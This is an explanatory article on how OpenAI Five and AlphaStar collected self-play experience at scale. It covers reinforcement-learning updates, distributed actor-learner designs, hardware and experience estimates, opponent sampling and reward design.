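# Massively Parallel Self-Play in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, and What It Showed About Scaling Experience Collection

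## How game-playing agents learn from many games at once

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are programs that learned to play two difficult video games, Dota 2 and StarCraft II respectively, from very large numbers of simulated matches running at the same time. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five between June 2018 and April 2019, when it beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, two games to none. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 2019, and the finished program was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked StarCraft II players. Both projects used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and self-play, in which its opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaStar also learned from recorded human games before self-play began.

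In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) attribute OpenAI Five's success mainly to the scale of its training. Judging that claim requires knowing how such agents learn and where in the process extra games can help.

### Policy, reward and update

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, here a game. At each timestep it receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. In OpenAI Five, a timestep is four frames of the game engine, or 0.133 seconds of game time. The policy is a function that takes what the agent has observed and gives a probability for every available action. The agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities, so it keeps trying alternatives. In both projects the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers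 called parameters. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million parameters. Training changes them so that the policy collects more reward.

The raw material of training is the rollout, a stretch of play that comes from running the policy in the simulated game and recording what happened. Rewards often come late. A win may follow thousands of actions, and the result alone does not show which of them helped. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes this as the problem of "temporal credit assignment". The usual remedy is a value estimate, written V(s), which predicts the total future reward from situation s. After each action the training program compares the prediction before the action with the reward plus the prediction after it:

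δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and ignore the discount, so that V is the chance of winning. If an action moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.55, δ is +0.05, meaning the action turned out better than expected. Practical systems combine δ over many timesteps to estimate the action's advantage, Â, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that situation.

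Policy-gradient methods turn advantages into changes of the parameters θ:

ĝ = average over the batch of [ ∇θ log πθ(a|s) · Â ]

πθ(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇θ points in the direction that makes that action more likely. Actions with a positive advantage therefore become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The batch size is the number of timesteps in the average.

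OpenAI Five used a refinement of this method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. Rollouts take a lot of computation, so it helps to take several update steps on the same data, but with the plain formula this often produces destructively large changes to the policy. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that produced the data. Once that ratio has moved in the favourable direction beyond a band around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further does not improve the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with this band averaged 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39.

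### Self-play

A game-playing agent also needs opponents. People cannot play millions of practice games, and a scripted opponent stops being useful once the agent beats it every time. An opponent that is far too strong does not help either, because an agent that always loses learns little about which of its actions were good. Self-play avoids these problems by having the same policy control both sides, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the agent and matches stay close throughout training. Each game also provides experience from two points of view.

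Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon showed early on that a network could learn through self-play starting from random parameters. Its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in human games. It learned elementary tactics within a few thousand games and subtler concepts after some tens of thousands. The best network without hand-made inputs trained on 200,000 games and roughly matched an earlier Tesauro program that had learned from expert play. Tesauro also reported substantial improvement as the network and the amount of training grew.

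A known weakness of self-play is that an agent training only against its current self may cycle through strategies without improving. This can happen in some games because strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give this as a reason for adding past versions and specialised opponents to AlphaStar's training. OpenAI took the simpler precaution of having the latest policy play itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%.

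### Two long games with hidden information

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. In StarCraft II, players run an economy and command hundreds of units. In both games, a player sees only part of what the opponent is doing and has to infer the rest.

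A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 timesteps for OpenAI Five, whereas chess usually takes about 80 moves and Go about 150. At an average timestep, OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. StarCraft II games last only around ten minutes, but each action specifies what to do, with which units, where, and when to act next, which gives about 10^26 possible combinations per step. Because so many decisions contribute to each result, one game gives only weak evidence about any one of them, so an agent needs a great many games.

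### What parallel games add

The most obvious benefit of running games in parallel is more data per hour. A single copy of Dota 2 at normal speed yields 7.5 timesteps a second. OpenAI Five's largest batches held 2,949,120 timesteps, so one copy of the game would have needed more than four days to collect enough data from one team's play for a single update.

Parallel games also make the data less repetitive. Successive timesteps of one game are nearly alike, so a network that updates on them in order adjusts too much to whatever is happening in that game. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that parallel agents are in many different situations at any moment, so their pooled data changes less over time. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the same explanation. The older solution was experience replay,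 which stores past play and samples from it at random.

Updates also become less noisy. An action may precede a win only by luck, and averaging over more play cancels some of that luck. For independent samples, the error of an average varies inversely with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as much data cuts the noise to a tenth. Timesteps from one game are far from independent, so 50,000 timesteps from a thousand games reduce the noise more than 50,000 from two or three. Returns diminish as the amount of data grows, and researchers use a quantity called the gradient noise scale to predict where this sets in.

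In an invented example of such a system, 1,000 simulators, called actors, play games to produce data, and one machine, called the learner, uses the data to update the network. Each actor produces 10 timesteps a second and uploads its recording every ten seconds. The learner averages over 50,000 timesteps in each update, and this number is the batch size. An update takes five seconds, after which the learner publishes a new, numbered version of the policy.

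In this example, the actors produce 10,000 timesteps a second and the learner consumes them at the same rate, so each timestep is used in one update on average, and sample reuse is 1. If the learner were twice as fast, sample reuse would be 2. If an actor fetches version 40 of the model and plays for ten seconds while the learner publishes versions 41 and 42, the actor's recording is two versions old when it arrives, so its staleness is 2. If the actor instead sent its recording only at the end of a 20,000-timestep game, the staleness would be 400.

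Data is on-policy if it comes from the version now being updated, and off-policy otherwise. The policy-gradient formula assumes that the current policy chose the actions, but older data comes from an earlier policy, in situations that the current one may no longer reach. Purely on-policy training on whole games was not practical for Dota 2. Berner and colleagues note that each update would have had to wait for a complete game from the latest version, which could take up to two hours. Large systems therefore train on somewhat outdated data and either limit how outdated it is or correct for it.

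### Systems that separated acting from learning

TD-Gammon did everything in one process, adjusting its network after every move. Gorila, a DeepMind system from 2015, spread the work over 130 machines. As Mnih and colleagues describe it, 100 processes each ran their own copy of an Atari console game, kept their own replay memory and computed their own updates, which they sent to a central store of parameters. On many games it reached the score of DQN, DeepMind's earlier single-machine agent, more than 20 times faster. Mnih and colleagues' own method, A3C, ran up to 16 threads on one ordinary computer. Its contribution was to show that parallel play could do the stabilising work of a replay memory, which opened the way to on-policy methods. Each thread still both played and learned. (The name stands for "asynchronous advantage actor-critic"; the "actor" there is the policy and the "critic"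 the value estimate, not two kinds of machine.)

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero used one set of chips to generate self-play games of chess, shogi or Go and a much smaller set to train the network. In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a new version had to win 55% of its games against the previous best before it could generate training games. AlphaZero always generated games with the latest parameters, and it trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours. It searched ahead through possible moves using the exact rules of the game, whereas OpenAI Five and AlphaStar acted directly on the policy's output.

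With IMPALA, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, had actors send complete sequences of play to a central learner, which did all the updating. This reached 250,000 game frames a second, over 30 times the rate of A3C on a single machine, but the learner could run several updates ahead of the actors. Their correction, V-trace, weights each piece of data by

min( ρ̄, π(a|s) / μ(a|s) )

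where π is the current policy, μ the older one that chose the action, and ρ̄ a cap. If the current policy is half as likely to take the action, the data counts half as much. The cap stops a few unusual samples from dominating, at the price that the value estimates then describe a policy somewhere between the old one and the new. AlphaStar adopted V-trace.

Ape-X, introduced in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018), combined this division of labour with a shared replay memory. Its 360 actors each ran on one processor core, with their own rate of random actions, and added their experiences to the memory. A single learner sampled from that memory, drawing the most surprising experiences more often. The actors sent experience rather than gradients partly because experience goes out of date more slowly.

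### Speed, total experience and final strength

Claims that massive self-play "works" can mean three things:

- Parallel data shortens training. The test is the wall-clock time, meaning elapsed real time, that small and large fleets of simulators need to reach the same skill.
- More total experience makes the agent stronger. The test is whether skill keeps rising as one system trains for longer.
- Wider parallel collection raises the plateau, the level at which further training stops helping. The test is to run narrow and wide systems until both flatten out, then compare them.

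A thousand simulators running for one day and a hundred running for ten days both produce 1,000 days of simulated play, summed across all matches. If the two resulting agents are equally strong, using more simulators only saved nine days. But if the agent trained with more simulators is still stronger after both have stopped improving, collecting games in parallel changed what the agent could learn.

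A3C's results are mainly about speed. Averaged over seven Atari games, it reached a fixed score 12.5 times faster with 16 threads than with one. One-step Q-learning, a simpler method in the same experiments, sped up 24.1 times, which is more than the number of threads can explain. Mnih and colleagues found that this method often needed less data to make the same progress when more threads ran. A measured speedup can therefore include both faster collection and better learning from each timestep.

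The method that learns fastest does not always end with the highest reward. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other methods on 49 Atari games. Measured by average reward over all of training, which favors fast learning, PPO was best in 30 games and ACER, a method that reuses old data, was best in 18. Measured by reward at the end of training, ACER was best in 28 games and PPO in 19.

Ape-X comes closest to showing that parallel collection raises the score at which learning levels off. Horgan and colleagues trained it on six Atari games for 35 hours with between 8 and 256 actors. Scores rose consistently with the number of actors, although the learner made the same number of updates. The researchers suspected that a small group of actors settles on a mediocre strategy that a more varied group escapes. Fresher data did not fully explain the gain, because 32 actors with every experience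 copied eight times kept the memory as fresh as 256 actors did but scored worse. However, 256 actors also gather about 32 times as much experience as 8 in the same period, and at the rates they report, the average number of times each experience was reused fell from about 35 to about 1. A small group with more time might have caught up. The experiment is good evidence for the value of more and fresher experience, but weaker evidence that parallel collection itself helps.

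*Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang et al., 2025) lists parallel data collection, batch size and data reuse as separate things to scale. Large training runs rarely scale them separately. For example, when OpenAI doubled the batch size in its Dota 2 experiments, it doubled both the number of machines that played games and the number of processors that learned from them.

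## How OpenAI Five collected its experience

OpenAI Five collected its experience through Rapid, a training system OpenAI built to spread one reinforcement-learning experiment over thousands of rented cloud machines. OpenAI wrote in April 2019 that most of the project's research effort went into achieving and using that scale. The Dota 2 project had started on Kubernetes, a program for distributing work over a cluster of machines. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018), a new machine often needed 30 minutes to download the packaged game, which was about 17 gigabytes. In Datadog's recorded talk *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI* (2019), an OpenAI engineer explains that Kubernetes did not scale as far as the project needed at the time. Rapid gave each experiment its own machines and data store, so one overloaded experiment could not slow down another. It also hid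 the differences between cloud providers, which let OpenAI move the project from Microsoft's cloud to Google's with little disruption.

The final version of Rapid had four main parts:

- Rollout machines ran the game on ordinary processors (CPUs).
- Forward-pass GPUs ran the policy and chose the actions. A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once, and a forward pass is one calculation of a network's output from its input.
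- Optimizer GPUs updated the network. Together they were the system's learner.
- A controller stored the newest parameters for the other machines to fetch.

### From a game to an update

OpenAI Five collected its experience on rollout machines. OpenAI noted that Dota 2's rules take milliseconds to compute for each frame, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go program. OpenAI attached a small server to the game so that any machine on the network could start a match, read its state and send actions. At each timestep, the policy received the visible state of the match as about 16,000 numbers, such as the positions and health of units. Drawing the screen and learning from the image instead would have taken thousands more GPUs.

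The rollout machines ran the games at about half of normal speed. OpenAI found that slightly more than twice as many games fit on one machine this way, because a slower game uses less processor time per second. For example, if a machine could run 10 games at full speed and 21 at half speed, it would produce 10.5 seconds of play per second instead of 10. But a slower game takes longer to fill each recording, so the data is older when it reaches the learner.

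In June 2018, each rollout worker ran both the game and a copy of the agent. The final system moved the policy to separate GPUs, which handled requests from many games in batches of about 60. A GPU can process 60 observations in little more time than one, because it loads the network's parameters once for the whole batch. The policy also needed much more computation than it had in June 2018. Its core, a single layer of LSTM (a type of network that carries a memory from one timestep to the next), had grown from 1,024 units to 4,096. Five copies of the policy with identical parameters controlled the five heroes of a team, and each copy received an extra input that identified its hero.

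If the game had stopped to wait for each action, the CPUs and GPUs would have taken turns sitting idle. OpenAI avoided this by issuing every action one timestep late. After the engine sent the observation for timestep T, it simulated the next four frames while the GPUs computed an action. It then sent the observation for T+1 and received the action that the policy had chosen from observation T.

This made the agent slower to react. Berner and colleagues report a delay of 5 to 8 frames between an event and the agent's response, averaging 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for typical human visual reactions. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman calculated an average of 2.5 frames, or 82.5 milliseconds, for the earlier system. The averages differ by four frames, or one timestep. The change kept the hardware busy,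 but it also removed much of the agent's reaction-time advantage over human players.

Each rollout machine uploaded its recording every 256 timesteps, which is 34 seconds of play, or about a minute of real time because the game ran at half speed. Early in the project, it had sent only complete games. Parts of a game could be several hours and thousands of updates old when it reached the optimizers, and the resulting gradients were often useless or harmful.

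Recordings could not be arbitrarily short either, because the advantage of an action depends on what happens afterwards. OpenAI Five estimated it by adding up the prediction errors δ of the following timesteps, with weights that shrink:

Â(t) = δ(t) + (γλ)·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

Because λ was 0.95 and γ was very close to 1, an error 20 timesteps later counted about a third as much as an immediate one, and an error 256 timesteps later counted for almost nothing. Cutting a game into pieces of 256 timesteps therefore lost little information, except near the end of each piece.

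Each recording consisted of 16 samples of 16 timesteps. The length of a sample set how far back in time the training program traced the effect of the network's memory. Every optimizer GPU kept a buffer of up to 4,096 samples and drew 120 of them at random for each gradient step, the most that fitted in its memory. Drawing at random mixed timesteps from different games. The optimizer GPUs then averaged their gradients and all made the same change to their parameters, so the whole pool acted as a single learner with a very large batch. At the peak, the batch size was:

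120 samples × 16 timesteps × 1,536 GPUs = 2,949,120 timesteps

Each of these timesteps included the decisions of all five heroes on a team. For part of the run, each GPU took 128 samples, which gives 3,145,728 timesteps for the same number of GPUs.

After every 32 gradient steps, the optimizers published a new version of the parameters to the controller, which the forward-pass GPUs checked frequently for updates. OpenAI Five had reached version 220,076 by 5 April 2019, after about seven million gradient steps. Over roughly 180 days of training, that averages about one step every two seconds and about one new version a minute. A game running at half speed took about as long to fill a recording, so each recording could start with fresh parameters. Publishing after every step would have meant sending out 159 million parameters every two seconds. Each optimizer buffer held slightly more than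 the 3,840 samples used between versions (32 steps of 120 samples).

It took one to two minutes from publishing a version to receiving data it had produced. OpenAI aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1 and a sample reuse of about 1, because it found in tests that older or repeated data slowed learning.

Rollout machines and optimizers ran asynchronously, without waiting for each other. For comparison, OpenAI trained a synchronous version that used only data from the current policy and used each sample at most once. Both improved about equally with each published update to the parameters, but the asynchronous version reached a TrueSkill rating of 150 nearly three times as fast in wall-clock time. On OpenAI's TrueSkill scale, random play scores 0 and a simple hand-written bot about 105. The test covered only early training, so it does not show that asynchronous collection leads to a stronger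 final agent.

### Hardware and years of play

OpenAI first gave figures for the five-player system in June 2018, along with figures for its 2017 bot, which played Dota 2 one-on-one. The main training run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and its hardware varied as machines became available.

| | One-on-one bot, 2017 | OpenAI Five, June 2018 | OpenAI Five, main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 60,000 cores | 128,000 cores | 80,000 to 172,800 for running games |
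| GPUs | 256 | 256 | 480 to 1,536 for learning, 500 to 1,440 for choosing actions |
| Batch size | 8,388,608 observations | 1,048,576 observations | 983,040 to 3,145,728 timesteps |
| Simulated play per day | about 300 years | about 180 years | about 250 years on average |

The 2018 system collected less play per day than the 2017 bot, although it had more than twice as many CPU cores. Its matches had ten heroes instead of two, and each observation was about eleven times as large.

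Between June 2018 and the peak of the main run, the number of GPUs rose almost twelvefold, to nearly 3,000. The number of CPUs rose by only about a third, and daily experience rose by a similar proportion. So in June 2018, OpenAI Five was already playing a large share of the parallel games it would play at its peak. Most of the added hardware went into running and training a larger network and processing larger batches.

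Reports of how much experience OpenAI Five collected often mix two ways of counting. OpenAI's figure in June 2018 was 180 years of simulated match time a day. Counting each of the five heroes on a team separately gives 900 years a day, the total The Register reported for all five bots. Counting the heroes on both teams would give 1,800.

According to the June 2018 figures, the optimizers processed about 60 batches of 1,048,576 observations a minute, and a second of play produced 7.5 observations. If an observation means one team's view at one timestep, the optimizers processed about 380 years of play a day, roughly twice what the company said it collected. Either training on both teams in each match or using the same data twice would explain the difference.

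In an April 2019 post, OpenAI reported that the main run lasted ten months and produced 45,000 years of self-play, an average of 250 years a day. That average covers only the 180 days when the system was training. OpenAI lost the rest of the time to restarts and to going back to earlier versions after failed changes. Over the full ten months, the average was about 150 years a day.

Producing 250 years of play in a day would take about 91,000 matches running at once at normal speed, or about 180,000 at half speed. These numbers fit the size of the fleet, at one to two games per CPU, and Berner and colleagues write of simulation in "hundreds of thousands of instances". With ten heroes in each match, the forward-pass GPUs had to choose nearly seven million actions a second.

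Some parts of Rapid tolerated interruptions better than others. The 128,000 cores used in June 2018 were "preemptible", so Google rented them out cheaply but could take them back at any time. When it took one back, OpenAI lost only the matches in progress on that core. An interruption to the optimizers was more serious because they held the state of the training run. The engineer in the Datadog talk says that maintenance on machines with GPUs restarted experiments so often that a model sometimes made no progress. To avoid this, OpenAI checked each machine before using it and skipped any with maintenance due within the next hour.

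### What the computing figure leaves out

OpenAI estimated that OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of training computation by its match against the world champions on 13 April 2019. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. OpenAI (2018) made similar estimates of 8 petaflop/s-days for the one-on-one bot, 11 for the OpenAI Five of June 2018 and 35 for the version of 5 August 2018.

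To get the figure of 770, Berner and colleagues divided the run into periods with a constant network and batch size and added up, for each period:

32 × (number of versions) × (number of optimizer GPUs) × (operations per GPU per gradient step)

The best-known measure of the project's size comes from this formula, which counts only the optimizers. It leaves out the GPUs that chose actions, the CPUs that ran the games, failed attempts, and smaller experiments. The optimizers accounted for roughly 30% of the cost in dollars. Choosing actions accounted for another 30%, running the games 30%, and everything else, such as the controllers and the machines that tested the agent, about 10%. Collecting experience therefore cost about twice as much as learning from it.

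The figure also depends on when the team last chose to start training from scratch, which led Berner and colleagues to advise taking it "with a large grain of salt". OpenAI repeatedly transferred a trained network into a changed game or a larger design, a procedure it called surgery, and the choice of when to restart determines whether the earlier training counts towards the total.

### Opponents from the past

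OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself so that it could still counter strategies the current version no longer used. The system added the current policy to the pool of past opponents every ten versions. By April 2019 there had been about 220,000 versions, so the pool would have held about 22,000 candidates, most of them far too weak to be useful.

To find the useful ones, OpenAI gave every past opponent i a quality score qᵢ and selected it with probability

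pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / (sum of exp(q) over all past opponents)

A new opponent started with the highest score in the pool. If it beat the current agent, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N·pᵢ)

N is the number of past opponents. Dividing by pᵢ keeps opponents that appear often from losing points faster just because they play more games. The average rate at which a score falls then depends only on the current agent's win rate against that opponent. In a pool of 100 equally likely opponents, for example, N·pᵢ is 1, so a first defeat lowers an opponent's score by 0.01. After about 50 defeats, that opponent would appear half as often if the other scores did not change.

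When the agent was improving quickly, this rule soon removed old versions from its games. Later in training, it spread games against past opponents over many more versions. Berner and colleagues took this as a sign that progress had slowed, since much older versions could still challenge the current one.

### Keeping the games different

Running 180,000 games at once adds little if they all unfold in the same way. The policy chose its actions partly at random, which already made games diverge, but OpenAI also varied the conditions of play:

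- **Starting state.** Heroes began with random changes to their level, gold, armor, speed and other attributes.
- **Teams.** Each side received five heroes at random. A pool of 17 heroes allows 4,900,896 combinations of two teams.
- **Items.** The program randomly added, removed or swapped some of the equipment that each hero would normally buy.
- **Roshan.** This powerful monster offers a large reward to the team that kills it. Early agents always lost to it and learned to stay away, so OpenAI set its health at random between zero and the normal maximum, which sometimes made it easy to kill.
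- **Lanes.** Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases. At one stage the agents moved down a single lane as a group of five and gave up the resources on the others. OpenAI then assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and penalized it for leaving them.

Some of the evidence for this variety comes from the one-on-one bot. In March 2017 an early version beat scripted bots but played poorly against people, and it began to beat them after OpenAI randomized the properties of the units. When one test player later found a way to win consistently, OpenAI increased the randomization and the player started to lose. These were before-and-after observations, with no control group. OpenAI did run a controlled test of the lane assignments for OpenAI Five, and found that they provided little benefit.

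### What people built by hand

The amount of experience an agent needs also depends on how much its designers help it. In OpenAI Five, the largest help was the reward. Each hero received 5 points for a win, but also gained or lost points for many smaller events. A hero gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each unit of experience (the in-game resource that raises a hero's level), and lost 1 point for dying. Collecting 1,000 gold therefore earned a hero 6 points, more than winning the match did.

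The training program adjusted these numbers in three ways. It subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. Heroes gather resources much faster late in a match, and without this correction the training would have concentrated on the final stages. The remaining adjustment set how much the heroes shared:

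rᵢ = (1 − τ)·ρᵢ + τ·ρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ is a number OpenAI called "team spirit". At τ = 0 each hero kept its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five received the team's average. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during the main run. A low value early in training made it easier to link each hero's rewards to its own actions.

In a small experiment with the five-player game, OpenAI based the reward only on wins and losses. The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155, well above the hand-written bot, but needed far more experience than with the detailed reward. In a similar test with the one-on-one bot, training was about ten times slower and partly stalled. The total of 45,000 years is therefore specific to a system with a carefully designed reward, and is a poor guide to how much experience the same algorithm would need to learn from wins and losses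 alone.

Hand-written rules also set the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, chose which items to keep ready for use, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes. OpenAI gradually handed other decisions over to the policy, but left these to the rules because the agent was already winning without controlling them. Before a match, a separate program selected the heroes by searching through possible choices, using the network's predictions of who would win.

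OpenAI Five played a more limited game than professionals do, with 17 of the 117 heroes and no items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI trained it with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, but it did not learn the additional ones quickly enough to play them at a professional level by April 2019.

The network started from random parameters and never trained on recordings of people playing. Human games influenced its training only through the random items the program added to a hero's equipment, which it chose according to how often human players buy them for that hero.

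## How AlphaStar collected its experience

OpenAI Five started from random parameters, but DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, so it could already play StarCraft II well when self-play began. DeepMind then ran twelve copies of a training system, each with its own matches, learner and agent. The twelve agents played against one another and against frozen earlier versions of themselves.

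### Imitation before self-play

Some StarCraft II strategies are almost impossible to find by trial and error. Choi (2020), in *AlphaStar*, gives the example of the Banshee, a flying unit that can turn invisible. To use it well, a player must scout the enemy base, construct several buildings in the right order, produce the unit, research its invisibility, and then hide and reveal it at the right moments. A player who skips any step does worse than one who never tried, so an agent that changes its play a little at a time learns to avoid Banshees. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (October 2019) puts the chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge at almost zero, even with a strong self-play system.

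DeepMind took that prior knowledge from recordings of 971,000 online games by players in the top 22%, whose ratings were above 3,500 on a scale from 0 to about 7,000. StarCraft II has three playable races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), each with its own units and strategies, and DeepMind trained one policy for each. At every step of a recording, the network received what the player could see and assigned a probability to each possible choice. The training program then raised the probability of the choice the player had made.

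*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) reports an average length of about 11 minutes for a later, overlapping collection of games. At that length, 971,000 games add up to about 20 years of match time, or 40 if each player's time is counted separately.

DeepMind then continued training on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised AlphaStar's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss. AlphaStar already ranked above 84% of human players before it had played any games against itself.

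Every agent started self-play from these imitation policies. DeepMind did not bring in agents from earlier experiments, so all the self-play that produced the finished program took place during the 44 days of the final run. For OpenAI Five, the total self-play time depends on which restart one counts from.

Human games continued to influence training after self-play began. Every agent was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. The main agents, which DeepMind later tested against people, often also received a plan, called z, that summarized one side's play in a human game. It listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made, along with everything that appeared later in the game. The agent earned a bonus for staying close to the plan. For the first 20 items, the training program measured closeness by edit distance, the number of insertions,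 deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. Each type of bonus was active only 25% of the time, and in some games the agent had no plan and chose its own strategy.

Apart from these bonuses, the only reward was for the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar got no points for gathering resources or destroying units. It could learn from such a sparse reward partly because it could already play a complete game. DeepMind's experiments later confirmed that the human data mattered a great deal.

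### One agent's machines

The system that trained a single agent had three parts:

- About 150 processors with 28 cores each ran 16,000 matches at the same time, or almost four per core.
- Sixteen TPU devices chose the actions. A TPU is a Google chip for neural networks, and each device has eight cores. One device served 1,000 matches.
- Another 16 TPU devices, with 128 cores in total, worked together as the learner.

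OpenAI Five acted at fixed intervals, but AlphaStar's actions each specified how long to wait before the next observation. This delay averaged about 370 milliseconds and could last several seconds. An AlphaStar timestep therefore covered about eight game engine steps on average, and a ten-minute game took roughly 1,600 timesteps, compared with 20,000 for a game of Dota 2.

The TPUs processed requests from many matches in batches, as OpenAI's forward-pass GPUs did. They used only 55 million of the network's 139 million parameters to choose an action. The rest were for the value estimate, which only the learner used.

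The actors sent sequences of observations, actions and rewards to the learner, which stored them in memory and used each one twice. Each of the learner's 128 cores handled four sequences at a time, so each update averaged over 512 sequences. The learner processed about 50,000 timesteps a second, and the actors fetched the latest parameters every ten seconds.

DeepMind ran twelve copies of this system, one for each agent. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which describes an attempt at Tencent to build a similar agent with fewer machines, puts DeepMind's totals at 192,000 simultaneous matches, 50,400 CPU cores and 3,072 TPU cores. The TPU cores correspond to 384 devices, half for choosing actions and half for learning.

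| | OpenAI Five, main run | AlphaStar, one agent | AlphaStar, all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches at once | about 180,000 (estimate) | 16,000 | 192,000 |
| CPU cores running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 4,200 | 50,400 |
| Chips choosing actions | 500 to 1,440 GPUs | 16 TPU devices | 192 TPU devices |
| Chips learning | 480 to 1,536 GPUs | 16 TPU devices | 192 TPU devices |
| Days of training | about 180 | 44 | 44 |
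| Match time per day | about 250 years | about 25 or 50 years (estimate) | about 300 or 600 years (estimate) |

The two projects ran about the same number of matches at once. OpenAI used all of them to train one policy, while DeepMind divided them among twelve.

### How many years each agent played

Vinyals and colleagues report the speed of the learner but not the total amount of play. Multiplying that speed by the length of the run and the average time between observations gives an estimate:

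50,000 timesteps per second × 3,801,600 seconds × 0.37 seconds ≈ 7.0 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 2,200 years

This figure is uncertain mainly because the learner processed each timestep twice. If the 50,000 timesteps a second include both uses, only 25,000 were new, and the agent collected about 1,100 years of experience. The lower figure seems more likely, because the 50,000 is the number of timesteps the learner processed. Both figures assume that the learner ran at full speed for all 44 days and that the average wait stayed the same throughout training.

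At the lower figure, each match ran at a little under 60% of normal speed, much like OpenAI's half-speed games. At the higher figure, each ran at about 116% of normal speed.

The size of the league provides a partial check on the learner's reported speed of 50,000 timesteps a second. A main agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league every 2 billion timesteps, and the league had almost 900 copies by the end. From the rules for adding copies, Han and colleagues calculated that each main agent must have contributed about 86, or one every 12 hours. That works out to about 46,000 timesteps a second, which confirms the learner's speed but does not show whether the count includes reused timesteps.

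DeepMind published its own figure only for an earlier version, which beat two professional players in December 2018. *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, gives "up to 200 years" of real-time play for each agent over 14 days, with 16 TPUs per agent. That is at most about 14 years of play a day. The final version had 32 TPUs per agent and, by the estimates above, collected 25 or 51 years a day. If play scaled with the number of TPUs, doubling the earlier rate gives about 28 years a day, which also fits the lower estimate better.

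The final agents therefore had about five to eleven times as much experience as the January agents. They also had more to learn, because the January agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map and could see all visible units at once without moving a camera.

The estimate for all twelve agents is about 13,000 or 27,000 years of play, compared with 45,000 for OpenAI Five. The comparison is rough because the AlphaStar totals count the play of the agent being trained in each match, while the OpenAI figure counts match time, and every Dota 2 match has ten heroes.

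### Learning from older data

AlphaStar's learner used every timestep twice, whereas OpenAI kept its data fresh. This reuse halved the number of new timesteps needed to keep the learner busy, but it made the training data more off-policy.

AlphaStar trained on games played by older versions of its policy. It corrected for this with V-trace, IMPALA's rule for giving less weight to actions that the current policy has become less likely to choose. Choi explains that such weights are necessary because a distributed system collects data with older policies and because the learner trains on the same sequence more than once.

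This correction works less well in a game with as many possible actions as StarCraft II, because many of them have nearly the same effect. For example, sending a unit to one point on the map instead of the point next to it usually makes no difference, but a policy that has switched from one to the other gives the recorded action a much lower probability. V-trace then discounts the data even though the agent still plays the same way.

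The discounts also compound over time. To judge an action by something that happened 20 timesteps later, V-trace multiplies the weights of the timesteps in between. If every weight is 0.9, only 12% of the signal remains (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). An agent that learns only from winning and losing needs more of that signal, because its only reward comes at the end of the game.

DeepMind made three changes to deal with this. One was to calculate separate weights for the type of action, the waiting time and the remaining details. If the probability of each part has fallen to 0.8 of its old value, a combined weight would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, while each separate weight is 0.8.

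DeepMind also left the value estimate uncorrected, so it partly described how well older policies would have done. DeepMind accepted this bias because leaving out the correction made the estimate less noisy. It trained the estimate using TD(λ), a standard method, on a mixture of what happened later in the game and the network's own later predictions. To reduce the noise further, the value estimate also received the opponent's observations during training. The policy did not receive them, so the agent did not need them when it played against people.

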